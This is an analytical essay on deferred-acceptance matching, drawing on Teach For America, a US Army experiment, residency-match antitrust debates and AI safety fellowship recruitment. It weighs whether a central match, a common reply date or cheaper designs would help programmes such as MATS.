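Teach For America recruits graduates to spend two years teaching in disadvantaged areas. In Chicago, it held interview days where schools met candidates in rounds. A teacher who received an offer had to accept it or leave the programme, so schools had good reason to make offers in the first round.

The economist Jonathan Davis worked with the organisation to introduce deferred acceptance for secondary school teachers in 2014. Schools made the offers, but teachers could now keep the best one. Primary schools kept the old method that year, so Davis could compare how retention changed in the two groups.

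Davis (2017), in *The Short and Long Run Impacts of Centralized Clearinghouses*, estimated that the new method reduced the share of teachers who left during their two-year commitment by 9.9 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from people who would otherwise have dropped out before their summer training. An earlier draft, which found a slightly smaller effect, likened the improvement to that from raising new teachers' salaries by $8,000. The abstract of a later version, quoted in *Matching Teach For America Teachers to Schools, by Jonathan Davis* (2021), reports that retention rose by 6 to 12 per cent. About half of the teachers preferred their new match to the one they would probably have had, and very few did worse.

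The teachers were happier but no more effective. In the 2017 paper's estimates, they were 0.3 standard deviations less effective in their first year by the organisation's preferred measure, and almost equally effective in their second. Up to two-thirds of the first-year drop may reflect a shift towards schools with lower average performance. These estimates come from one city, and any other change that affected only secondary teachers in 2014 would distort them.

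### An experiment with 9,577 army officers

The US Army ran a much stronger test. Its officers regularly move to new posts, and each combination of rank and occupation is a separate market. In autumn 2019 the Army randomly chose which of 115 such markets would use deferred acceptance, with officers proposing. In the rest, career managers matched officers to posts by hand after looking at both sides' rankings.

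Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, followed the officers for two years:

| Outcome | Matched by hand | Difference with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who lost a job they preferred to someone the unit ranked lower | 9.6% | 3.2 points fewer |
| Average rank of the assigned job on the officer's list | 7.9 | 1.3 places better |
| Officers still in the Army after one year | 93.4% | 1.1 points more |
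| Officers still in the Army after two years | not reported | no clear difference |
| Officers with the top performance rating in the first year | 48.3% | no clear difference |
| Officers promoted within two years | about 30% | no clear difference |
| Changes managers made to each officer's match | 1.38 | 0.49 fewer |

The experiment was large enough to show that a big improvement in performance is unlikely. The true effect on the share of officers with top ratings probably lies between a fall of 2.2 points and a rise of 1.0. With the algorithm, managers finalised matches 3.4 days earlier on average.

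The algorithm helped officers more when their career managers were new to the job. Their one-year retention rose by 1.9 percentage points and their chance of promotion by 2.9 points. Experienced managers did about as well without the algorithm. The Army hadn't assigned managers to markets at random, and subgroup results are more likely to arise by chance, but it makes sense that a good procedure would help most where people had been matching badly.

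Officers and units also limited the algorithm's effect by agreeing to rank each other first. In both groups, about 45 per cent of matches paired an officer and a job that had ranked each other first. Deferred acceptance always matches such pairs, and the career managers usually did too.

Officers and units that ranked each other first might simply have liked each other best. To check, Davis and colleagues looked at units that advertised several identical jobs. If a unit has five identical openings and ranks an officer first for one of them, an officer who doesn't know which one should put it first about one time in five. Officers chose the right one far more often than that, which suggests that the unit had told them. Only 69 per cent of those who answered a later survey said they had been truthful about their first choice.

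The theorem that applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences assumes that employers' rankings are fixed, so it doesn't cover an Army unit that ranks an officer higher because the officer has promised to rank it first. Davis and colleagues expect such deals wherever the two sides interact repeatedly. The Army nevertheless now uses deferred acceptance in all its internal markets.

### What workers want and what the employer wants

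A company might do better to ignore its staff's preferences. *Stable Matching on the Job* (Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, 2024) studies a large organisation that used deferred acceptance to assign workers to managers and had a formula for scoring the value of each possible pairing. The paper compares the actual assignments with those that would have maximised this score.

| Assignment | Value to the firm, compared with random | How staff ranked it |
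|---|---|---|
| Chosen to suit the firm | 33% higher | About the same as random |
| Deferred acceptance | 5% higher | About 38 percentiles better |

Workers wanted jobs in which they could learn new skills, while executives wanted them to use the skills they had. The best workers and the best managers also tended to choose each other, whereas the firm would have spread them out. Even if everyone had tried to maximise the score of their own next job, the total would have been only 24 per cent above random, because raising it further required some people to accept a worse match.

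The score measures what executives believed a pairing was worth, not what the pair later produced. The comparison also leaves out the cost of people quitting jobs they disliked. Cowgill and colleagues therefore don't call either method a mistake. In a training programme, the workers' interest in new skills would be a reason to let them choose.

### Signals of interest

Employers who can't interview everyone have to guess who would accept an offer. Niederle and Roth note that economics departments sometimes avoid interviewing a candidate who seems too accomplished, because they can't tell whether the candidate is really interested or just applying widely to be safe. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each new economist signal special interest to only two employers, so signaling one means giving up a chance to signal another.

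Peter Coles and colleagues found in 2010 that a signal raised a candidate's chance of an interview. Part of the effect could come from candidates sending signals only where they already had a reasonable chance.

The Army's system showed units when an officer had ranked one of their jobs in the top 10 per cent. In a market with 200 jobs, an officer could send 20 of these signals and move them at any time before the deadline. A unit could learn little from a signal that an officer could send without giving anything up and withdraw a week later, which is perhaps one reason officers and units preferred to talk privately.

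Medical specialties began adding signals to residency applications in 2020, and some have given each applicant many, such as 30 in orthopaedic surgery. With so many, a signal no longer identifies a favourite, but programmes can pass over anyone who didn't send them one, so signals work more like a limit on applications. That may still be useful, because the residency match leaves applicants and hospitals to arrange their own interviews. When interviews moved online in 2020, travel costs stopped discouraging applicants from accepting more interviews than they needed.

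### Whether a match lowers pay

In 2002 three former residents sued the NRMP and the hospitals, arguing that the match was a conspiracy to hold down pay. Under the match's rules, a programme has to offer the same salary to everyone it hires for a given position, and candidates can't bargain after the result.

Posner illustrates the concern with two hospitals that each offer $60,000. A doctor prefers the first but would choose the second for $70,000, which the second would pay. The match assigns the doctor to the first hospital, and nobody discovers that a higher bid would have succeeded. Other doctors have the opposite preference, so both hospitals save money.

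The legal scholar George Priest had earlier noted that residents' salaries varied little. In the American northeast in 2001, the middle half of salaries fell between $35,930 and $39,401, while pay for new lawyers varied far more. Unlike Roth, Priest suggested that if hospitals can't compete on pay, early offers may be a benefit they use to compete instead, which a match takes away if it stops early offers. Roth replied that early hiring also occurs in markets where employers lack such power, and that it isn't necessarily efficient.

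Niederle and Roth compared the pay of medical fellows in specialties with and without a match. Across 1,148 programmes, average pay was about $42,200 without a match and $200 higher with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Within the same hospital, fellows in specialties with a match earned about $340 more, or less than 1 per cent. Abolishing the gastroenterology match hadn't led to bargaining. Of 63 programme directors, 59 paid all their fellows the same, and none adjusted an offer in response to a rival's.

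This comparison is good evidence that a match for one specialty has little effect on fellows' pay in that specialty. It is weaker evidence about the residency match. Every fellow was first a resident, and hospitals may set fellows' pay slightly above residents' pay. If the residency match lowered residents' pay, fellows' pay would then fall in every specialty, and comparing specialties would not reveal the effect.

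Theory doesn't settle whether the match lowers residents' pay, because models of fixed pay disagree. One model, by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin, gives the lawsuit some support. In it, a match shifts a good deal of money from residents to hospitals with little loss of efficiency. In 2015 Nikhil Agarwal estimated that residents would earn at least $23,000 less than the value of their work even in a competitive market without a match, because popular programmes have a fixed number of places and young doctors accept low pay to get the training. On that account, the shortage of good places, rather than the match, is the main reason pay is low.

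Before a court could decide the question, Congress confirmed in a provision of a 2004 pensions law that running or joining a residency match does not break antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. The court then dismissed the lawsuit. Posner attributes the provision to lobbying by hospitals.

The argument reopened in 2025, when the House Judiciary Committee began examining the exemption. In May that year, Posner helped bring a class action against the organisations behind a similar match for veterinarians, which the 2004 law does not mention. Employers usually set up and run these systems, and he argues that economists who design them may help employers avoid competition, intentionally or not.

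### Where a match has helped

McKinney and colleagues know of about 100 markets and submarkets that have used a stable match, and only a handful that abandoned one after it had worked for several years. Most of the successes are in medicine and related professions, where a match is easier to run because jobs start at the same time of year, each employer has a fixed number of places, and employers already belong to a professional body that can organise them.

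Fixed places matter because they make mistakes harder to fix. If a hospital has funding for two fellows and more candidates accept than it expected, it can't take a third. American graduate schools can usually take a few extra students, and they manage without a match. Most have agreed to leave offers open until 15 April and to let students withdraw an earlier acceptance until then. This agreement costs much less to run than a clearinghouse and removes most of the advantage of an exploding offer.

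A match also needs most of the market to join. After the gastroenterology collapse, the NRMP began requiring a specialty to commit at least 75 per cent of both its eligible programmes and its posts. A few large employers that stay out can take the strongest candidates early and give other employers a reason to do the same.

How much a clearinghouse achieves depends partly on what it replaces. Teach For America had forced people to take the first offer they got, and letting them compare offers kept many more in the programme. The Army already had career managers who read both sides' rankings, so a matching algorithm had less to correct.

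## Whether a central match would help AI safety fellowships and hiring

A central match is best at preventing very early offers, and AI safety fellowships have little of that problem. They make most of their offers between five and ten weeks before they start, whereas some American hospitals made offers two years ahead before they adopted a match. However, the fellowships' dates do force some applicants to answer one programme before hearing from another.

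### The 2026 calendar

| Programme | Applications closed | Decisions due | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 3 May | 22 May | 29 June to 28 August |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 3 May | 25 July | 14 September to 5 February |
| Astra | 3 May | – | 14 September to 5 February |
| MATS, autumn | 7 June | Late July or early August | 28 September to 4 December |
| MATS, winter | 6 September | Early to mid-November | 19 January to 10 April |

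Most of these dates come from the programmes' own announcements. Astra's exact dates come from Granted AI, a listings site that copied them from Astra's official page, and the date of MATS's autumn offers comes from another listings site, Opportunities for Youth (2026).

Suppose Noor applied to Pivotal, OpenAI and MATS's autumn round. If Pivotal offered her a place on 22 May, she probably had to answer before MATS closed its applications and two months before OpenAI's last date for decisions. But she could safely accept, because Pivotal ended 17 days before OpenAI's fellowship began. She would have to give something up only if Pivotal offered to extend her project. Extensions last up to six months, and about 90 per cent of applicants in the previous cohort received one (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*).

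She could take only one of the OpenAI and MATS programmes because they overlapped for ten weeks. If OpenAI accepted her on 25 July and wanted an answer within a few days, she had to decide before knowing whether MATS would take her. If OpenAI turned her down, she could wait for MATS, and if MATS also said no, she had until 6 September to apply for its winter round.

Only two of the three programmes competed for Noor, and their decisions came a week or two apart. OpenAI could have solved her problem by giving applicants until mid-August to accept or decline an offer.

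Anthropic's fellowship fits this calendar less well. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reported four-month cohorts starting in May and July, so someone who joined in July would still be there when the September programmes began.

The September programmes meet some of the conditions for a match. OpenAI, Astra and MATS started within two weeks of each other, and each programme can take only as many fellows as its mentors have time for. Constellation already hosts OpenAI's fellows alongside its own and answers questions from applicants to both programmes. But no professional body can require programmes to join. MATS also recruits three times a year, so a candidate who misses out can try again within months, whereas a doctor usually waits a year.

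### Short deadlines and rival offers

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the clearest case of an offer with a short deadline. The writer won a place in the OpenAI safety team's stream at MATS for autumn 2026 and had a few days to accept. They were about to start a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University, and had to withdraw and cancel their housing in a hurry. But Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship had already rejected them, so the deadline did not stop them from comparing fellowships. An earlier decision would have helped them more than extra time to reply.

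yeedrag, the blogger who logged 22 hours on an application to MATS, received offers from both Astra and ERA. After accepting Astra's, yeedrag turned down a final interview with LASR Labs, a research programme in London. LASR had spent some time on a candidate it could not get, but its place was still free for someone else.

MATS has not explained why 18 of its offers for summer 2026 had not been accepted by May. Nobody has published a count of candidates who held two offers at once, or of offers with short deadlines. There is also no evidence that programmes are making offers earlier to beat their rivals. A month after the Astra deadline, one applicant asked under Constellation's forum announcement whether anyone had heard back from the coding round.

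Programmes do recruit from the same pool over time. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found that 139 of 647 alumni of nine fellowships (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. They mostly did these one after another, so the figure doesn't show that programmes competed for the same people at the same time. It does suggest that a poor first placement matters less in AI safety than in medicine, because a fellow can often do a second programme soon afterwards.

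### The match inside MATS

MATS already runs a partial match. MATS combines the mentors' rankings with applicants' own rankings of streams, and sends each successful applicant a single offer. MATS's records for summer 2026 give the results for the 108 people who had accepted by May:

| Position of the stream on the fellow's list | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
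| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not listed, often because the fellow gave no list | 18 | 17% |

A better algorithm would probably not have given many more people their first choice, because no algorithm can offer a choice to an applicant whom only one stream wants. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people. Together they made 206 rankings, while 189 people appeared on at least one stream's list. The 206 rankings leave out the smaller streams and one popular mentor, but the typical ranked applicant was probably still on only one or two lists.

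A match that included OpenAI, Astra and MATS would mainly affect the strongest candidates, because several programmes might want them, and would change little for most others.

### How much better sorting could add

A central match can put fellows where they do better work, fill places that would otherwise stay empty, and save time, but it can't create new places.

Suppose two programmes take 100 fellows each. Some of the 200 would do better research at the first programme and others at the second. The difference between what a fellow would produce at each follows a bell curve, centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ. If r is the correlation between the predicted difference and the true one, sorting people by the prediction raises average output, compared with random placement, by

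gain = 0.4 · r · σ

If σ is 20 per cent of an average fellow's output, perfect predictions raise output by 8 per cent, as much as adding 16 fellows to the 200. Weaker predictions add proportionally less. The last column assumes that separate applications already achieve half the possible gain, because people tend to apply where they expect to do well.

| Correlation (r) | Gain over random placement | Equivalent in extra fellows | Added by a match |
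|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.0% | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 8 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 2 | 1 |

The true correlation is probably near the bottom of the table. Applications to MATS predicted mentors' ratings only weakly, and the MATS analysis calls fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". Those predictions were about how good a fellow would be. Predicting where the same fellow would do better is harder, because it means estimating two results and subtracting one from the other. Much of what the results share, such as general ability, cancels out, but the errors in the estimates remain.

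The assumed σ could be too low. Häberli and colleagues say that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background. If σ were 40 per cent, every gain in the table would double.

MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a job advertisement, puts the programme's intake at about 300 fellows a year. Suppose the programmes in a match took 500 fellows a year between them. With σ at 20 per cent and r at 0.3, better sorting would add 1.2 per cent, equivalent to six fellowships, worth about $260,000 a year at MATS's rate of $43,200 per fellow. With r at 0.1, the gain would be worth less than $90,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of organising a match.

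### Empty places and wasted hours

Filling an empty place adds a whole fellow's work, so it is worth far more than moving a fellow to a slightly better stream. MATS finished three short of its target of 80 in winter 2024–25. If 500 places had the same shortfall, 19 would be empty, and the loss would be about three times the estimated gain from sorting. A match would fill some of these places, because nobody could hold one offer while waiting for another. A quick second round, or a waiting list like MATS's, could fill them too.

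A match alone saves applicants little time, since programmes still need to read applications and hold interviews before they can rank anyone. A shared application would save more. The 61 hours yeedrag spent included about 13 hours on six general forms and 6 hours on three coding tests. Replacing these with one four-hour form and one two-hour test would have saved 13 hours. Most of the rest went on essays, work tests and interviews for particular mentors or programmes, which a common form can't replace.

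Limiting the number of streams each person can apply to could save a similar amount of time. The successful applicant to the OpenAI stream spent 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words for nine streams, and eight rejected them. The applicant later recommended applying to three to five. At the same pace, four streams would have taken 9 to 11 hours. MATS had already advised that applying to more streams brings little benefit, so advice alone may not persuade applicants to choose fewer.

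### Permanent jobs

A match makes much less sense for permanent jobs. Employers advertise when they have money or when someone leaves, so few comparable posts are open at any one time. Pay also varies widely between employers, and a senior candidate may want to negotiate, which a standard match doesn't allow.

Waiting for a match would also leave posts empty. On McAleese's figures, the field adds about 230 posts a year. If employers filled them through a match every three months, each post would wait six weeks on average, and the field would lose 29 years of work annually. If the match improved output by the same 1.2 per cent and people stayed for three years, the field would gain back only about eight of those years. The loss would be smaller if employers used the wait for interviews they would have held anyway.

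Many senior searches are for a particular kind of person, and sometimes for one individual. A group that wants a research director may have three people in mind, none of whom is looking for a job. It has to persuade one of them to move, and a ranked list doesn't help with that.

Junior posts are more promising, at least when many candidates become available together. OpenAI's and Astra's fellows all finish on 5 February 2027. Employers could interview them in the same few weeks and agree not to require answers before a shared date. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Astra already has a team that helps fellows move into full-time jobs. That team could coordinate the dates.

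### Cheaper designs

Several simpler changes could provide much of the benefit of a match. Programmes have tried parts of most of them.

| Design | Problem it addresses | What programmes have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Common reply date | Candidates must answer one programme before hearing from another | Shared closing and starting dates, but no shared reply date |
| Shared application | Candidates repeat forms and tests | Astra accepted MATS's coding scores and references |
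| A few preference signals | Programmes can't tell who would accept | Only unlimited signals, inside MATS |
| Standard mentor evaluations | Employers can't compare references | MATS mentors give each fellow four marks |
| Passing on finalists | Strong runners-up have to start again | One MATS mentor interviews people another cannot take |
| Short work trials | Written applications predict little | Fellows in one MATS stream try projects for a week |
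| Second round | Places stay empty | MATS keeps a waiting list |

A common reply date would be the easiest to introduce. For the September programmes, only OpenAI, Constellation and MATS would need to agree that nobody has to answer before, say, 15 August. American graduate schools have a similar agreement. However, programmes would learn later which places they still had to fill, so a second round should follow within days. The American match for psychology internships has a formal second phase, and National Matching Services' *Algorithm & Rankings* explains that if a programme has no acceptable candidates in the first phase, its places carry over to the second automatically.

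Like the Army's signals, those at MATS have required no sacrifice from applicants. MATS's first form let applicants name the streams that interested them without limiting them to a few, and the analysis of summer 2026 concluded that naming a stream early gave them no meaningful advantage. Mentors would learn more if each applicant had only two signals for all the September programmes, as new economists do for their whole job market.

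Work trials give both sides better information than essays do. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes how Anthropic's mentors share one application and pitch projects after the fellows arrive. Fellows have about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences, and they start on an assigned project in the second week. MATS ran the same arrangement in the summer round with dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Fellows therefore rank projects after working on them, unlike medical students, who rank hospitals after little more than an interview.

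This works only after a programme has admitted its fellows, who take a risk by accepting a place before they know their project. LASR admits people first, then forms teams and pairs them with projects. yeedrag disliked this approach because an applicant with a specific research interest might find that none of the projects suited it.

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability stream at MATS, uses a longer trial. For summer 2026 he planned to train about 32 people online for five weeks and admit about eight of them to the full programme. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, said he would interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda could not take. This is a small version of passing finalists between programmes. Conmy can see what each person produced, so he doesn't have to rely on a recommendation.

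Standard evaluations would first need to be improved. The four marks that MATS mentors give mostly reflect a single overall impression, and one mentor's 7 may be another's 9. Programmes could ask all their mentors to rate the same few sample projects, so that an employer could adjust for how generously or harshly each mentor marks.

### What could go wrong

A central system could replace several independent judgements with one. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship both rejected the applicant whom OpenAI's researchers later accepted through MATS. MATS rejected yeedrag, whom Astra and ERA accepted. If all these programmes had relied on one score, either applicant might have been rejected by all of them.

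Suppose three programmes each score applicants, and each score correlates at 0.5 with ability, with unrelated errors. The average of the three scores correlates at 0.71. If the programmes save money by sharing one score, the correlation stays at 0.5 and all three overlook the same people. A central body could therefore improve selection by combining separate reviews, or narrow it by replacing them with a single review. A match doesn't require programmes to do either, since each can still write its own ranking.

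A shared test would likewise spread its mistakes across the programs that use it, and Astra has already reused scores from MATS's coding test, whose value is doubtful. The strengths that matter also differ by stream. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that interpretability streams gave most weight to mathematics and relevant research, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. It suggests trying separate scores for each group of streams.

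The central score would be a poor substitute for the mentors' own rankings. Among the people each stream ranked, the correlation between the score and the mentors' order averaged only about 0.15. It varied between streams from −0.60 to +0.88, roughly the spread that chance would produce with such short lists. Mentors were either noticing things the score missed or ranking people partly at random, and these data can't distinguish the two.

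A central match could expose candidates' private information. yeedrag reports that MARS, a part-time research programme, accidentally sent a rejection email that revealed everyone else it had rejected in that round. A shared database would hold many more rejections, along with references and private rankings. Candidates may not want Anthropic to know that they ranked it fourth, especially if they plan to apply for a job there later.

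Even accurate information about rival offers could hurt candidates. Liaison's *Reviewing Applicants with Competing Offers and Shared Decisions* describes reports that let programmes using a common application service see which of their applicants have offers elsewhere. A fellowship could use such a report to release a candidate's place as soon as they accept one elsewhere. It could also decide not to make offers to candidates who already have better ones. A safer design would reveal only acceptances.

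Rival companies would face legal risks as well. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and MATS pays $1,600. If programmes used a match to agree on stipends, or even to share their planned offers, they could break competition law. The exemption that protects the American medical match does not cover AI fellowships. Programmes should take legal advice before starting a match, and each should set and publish its stipend independently before ranking begins. A first trial among nonprofits would be simpler, but it would leave out OpenAI.

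### A trial

Programmes could test a central match without changing anyone's placement. Before the September 2027 programmes make offers, finalists would privately rank every stream still considering them, and each stream would rank its finalists. A neutral researcher would hold the lists while Constellation, MATS and, if it repeats its pilot, OpenAI made offers as usual. Afterwards, the researcher would run deferred acceptance on the lists and compare the results with the actual placements.

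The researcher would mainly count cases in which a fellow and a stream would both have preferred each other to what they got. If fewer than one fellow in 20 were affected, a common reply date and a second round would probably be enough. People might fill in their lists carelessly, since nothing depended on them, so the researcher should check whether candidates who received two offers chose the one they had ranked higher.

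If the count was higher, the programmes could run a trial of a real match the following year. They would group streams by research area, so that few candidates applied across groups, and choose at random which groups used the match. For comparison, the other groups would use the best simple alternative, a common reply date and a second round.

| Outcome | When to measure it |
|---|---|
| Fellows and streams that would both rather have each other | After all offers are settled |
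| Places empty on the first day | At the start |
| Hours spent by applicants, mentors and staff | During selection |
| Fellows who leave early or ask to change streams | During the programme |
| Research quality, rated by outsiders who don't know how the fellow was matched | At the end |
| Fellows working in AI safety | One year later |

The trial would be too small to detect a research gain of the size estimated above. If fellows' output varies with a standard deviation of 40 per cent, a gain of 1.2 per cent is 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80 per cent probability would take about 17,000 fellows in each group, many times more than the field trains in a year. The programmes should therefore base their decision on the first four outcomes and use the research ratings to check that the match has done no serious harm.
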